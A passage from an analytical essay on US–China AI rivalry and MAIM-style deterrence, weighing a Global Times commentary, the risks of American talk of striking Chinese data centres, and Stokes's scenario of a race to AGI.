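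The commentary also contains no threat to American data centres. A government that wanted to practise MAIM could easily have used it to remind Washington that its data centres were vulnerable too. The Global Times said that China "will not let this fantasy succeed", but called for open international cooperation on AI and did not explain how China would respond to an attack. This is weak evidence, since one commentary may reflect little more than its writer's anger, but the official statements discussed earlier contain no such threats either.

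American discussion of strikes may make China more willing to take risks, because it gives Chinese leaders a reason to raise h and to fear for their own AI projects. They could respond by moving data centres underground or inland, spying more on American plans or, if they thought an American strike was close, attacking first.

Stokes imagines that a surprise breakthrough brings China close to AGI first, and the United States has to decide how far to go to stop it. China would be in roughly the same position if it feared an American advantage. Stokes, an American analyst, is willing to discuss bombing but puts it last, even though American bombers can reach targets across China and the American nuclear arsenal is much larger than China's. Chinese planners would have even stronger reasons to try theft and sabotage first, because they have few conventional weapons that can reach the American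 mainland and more to fear from retaliation.
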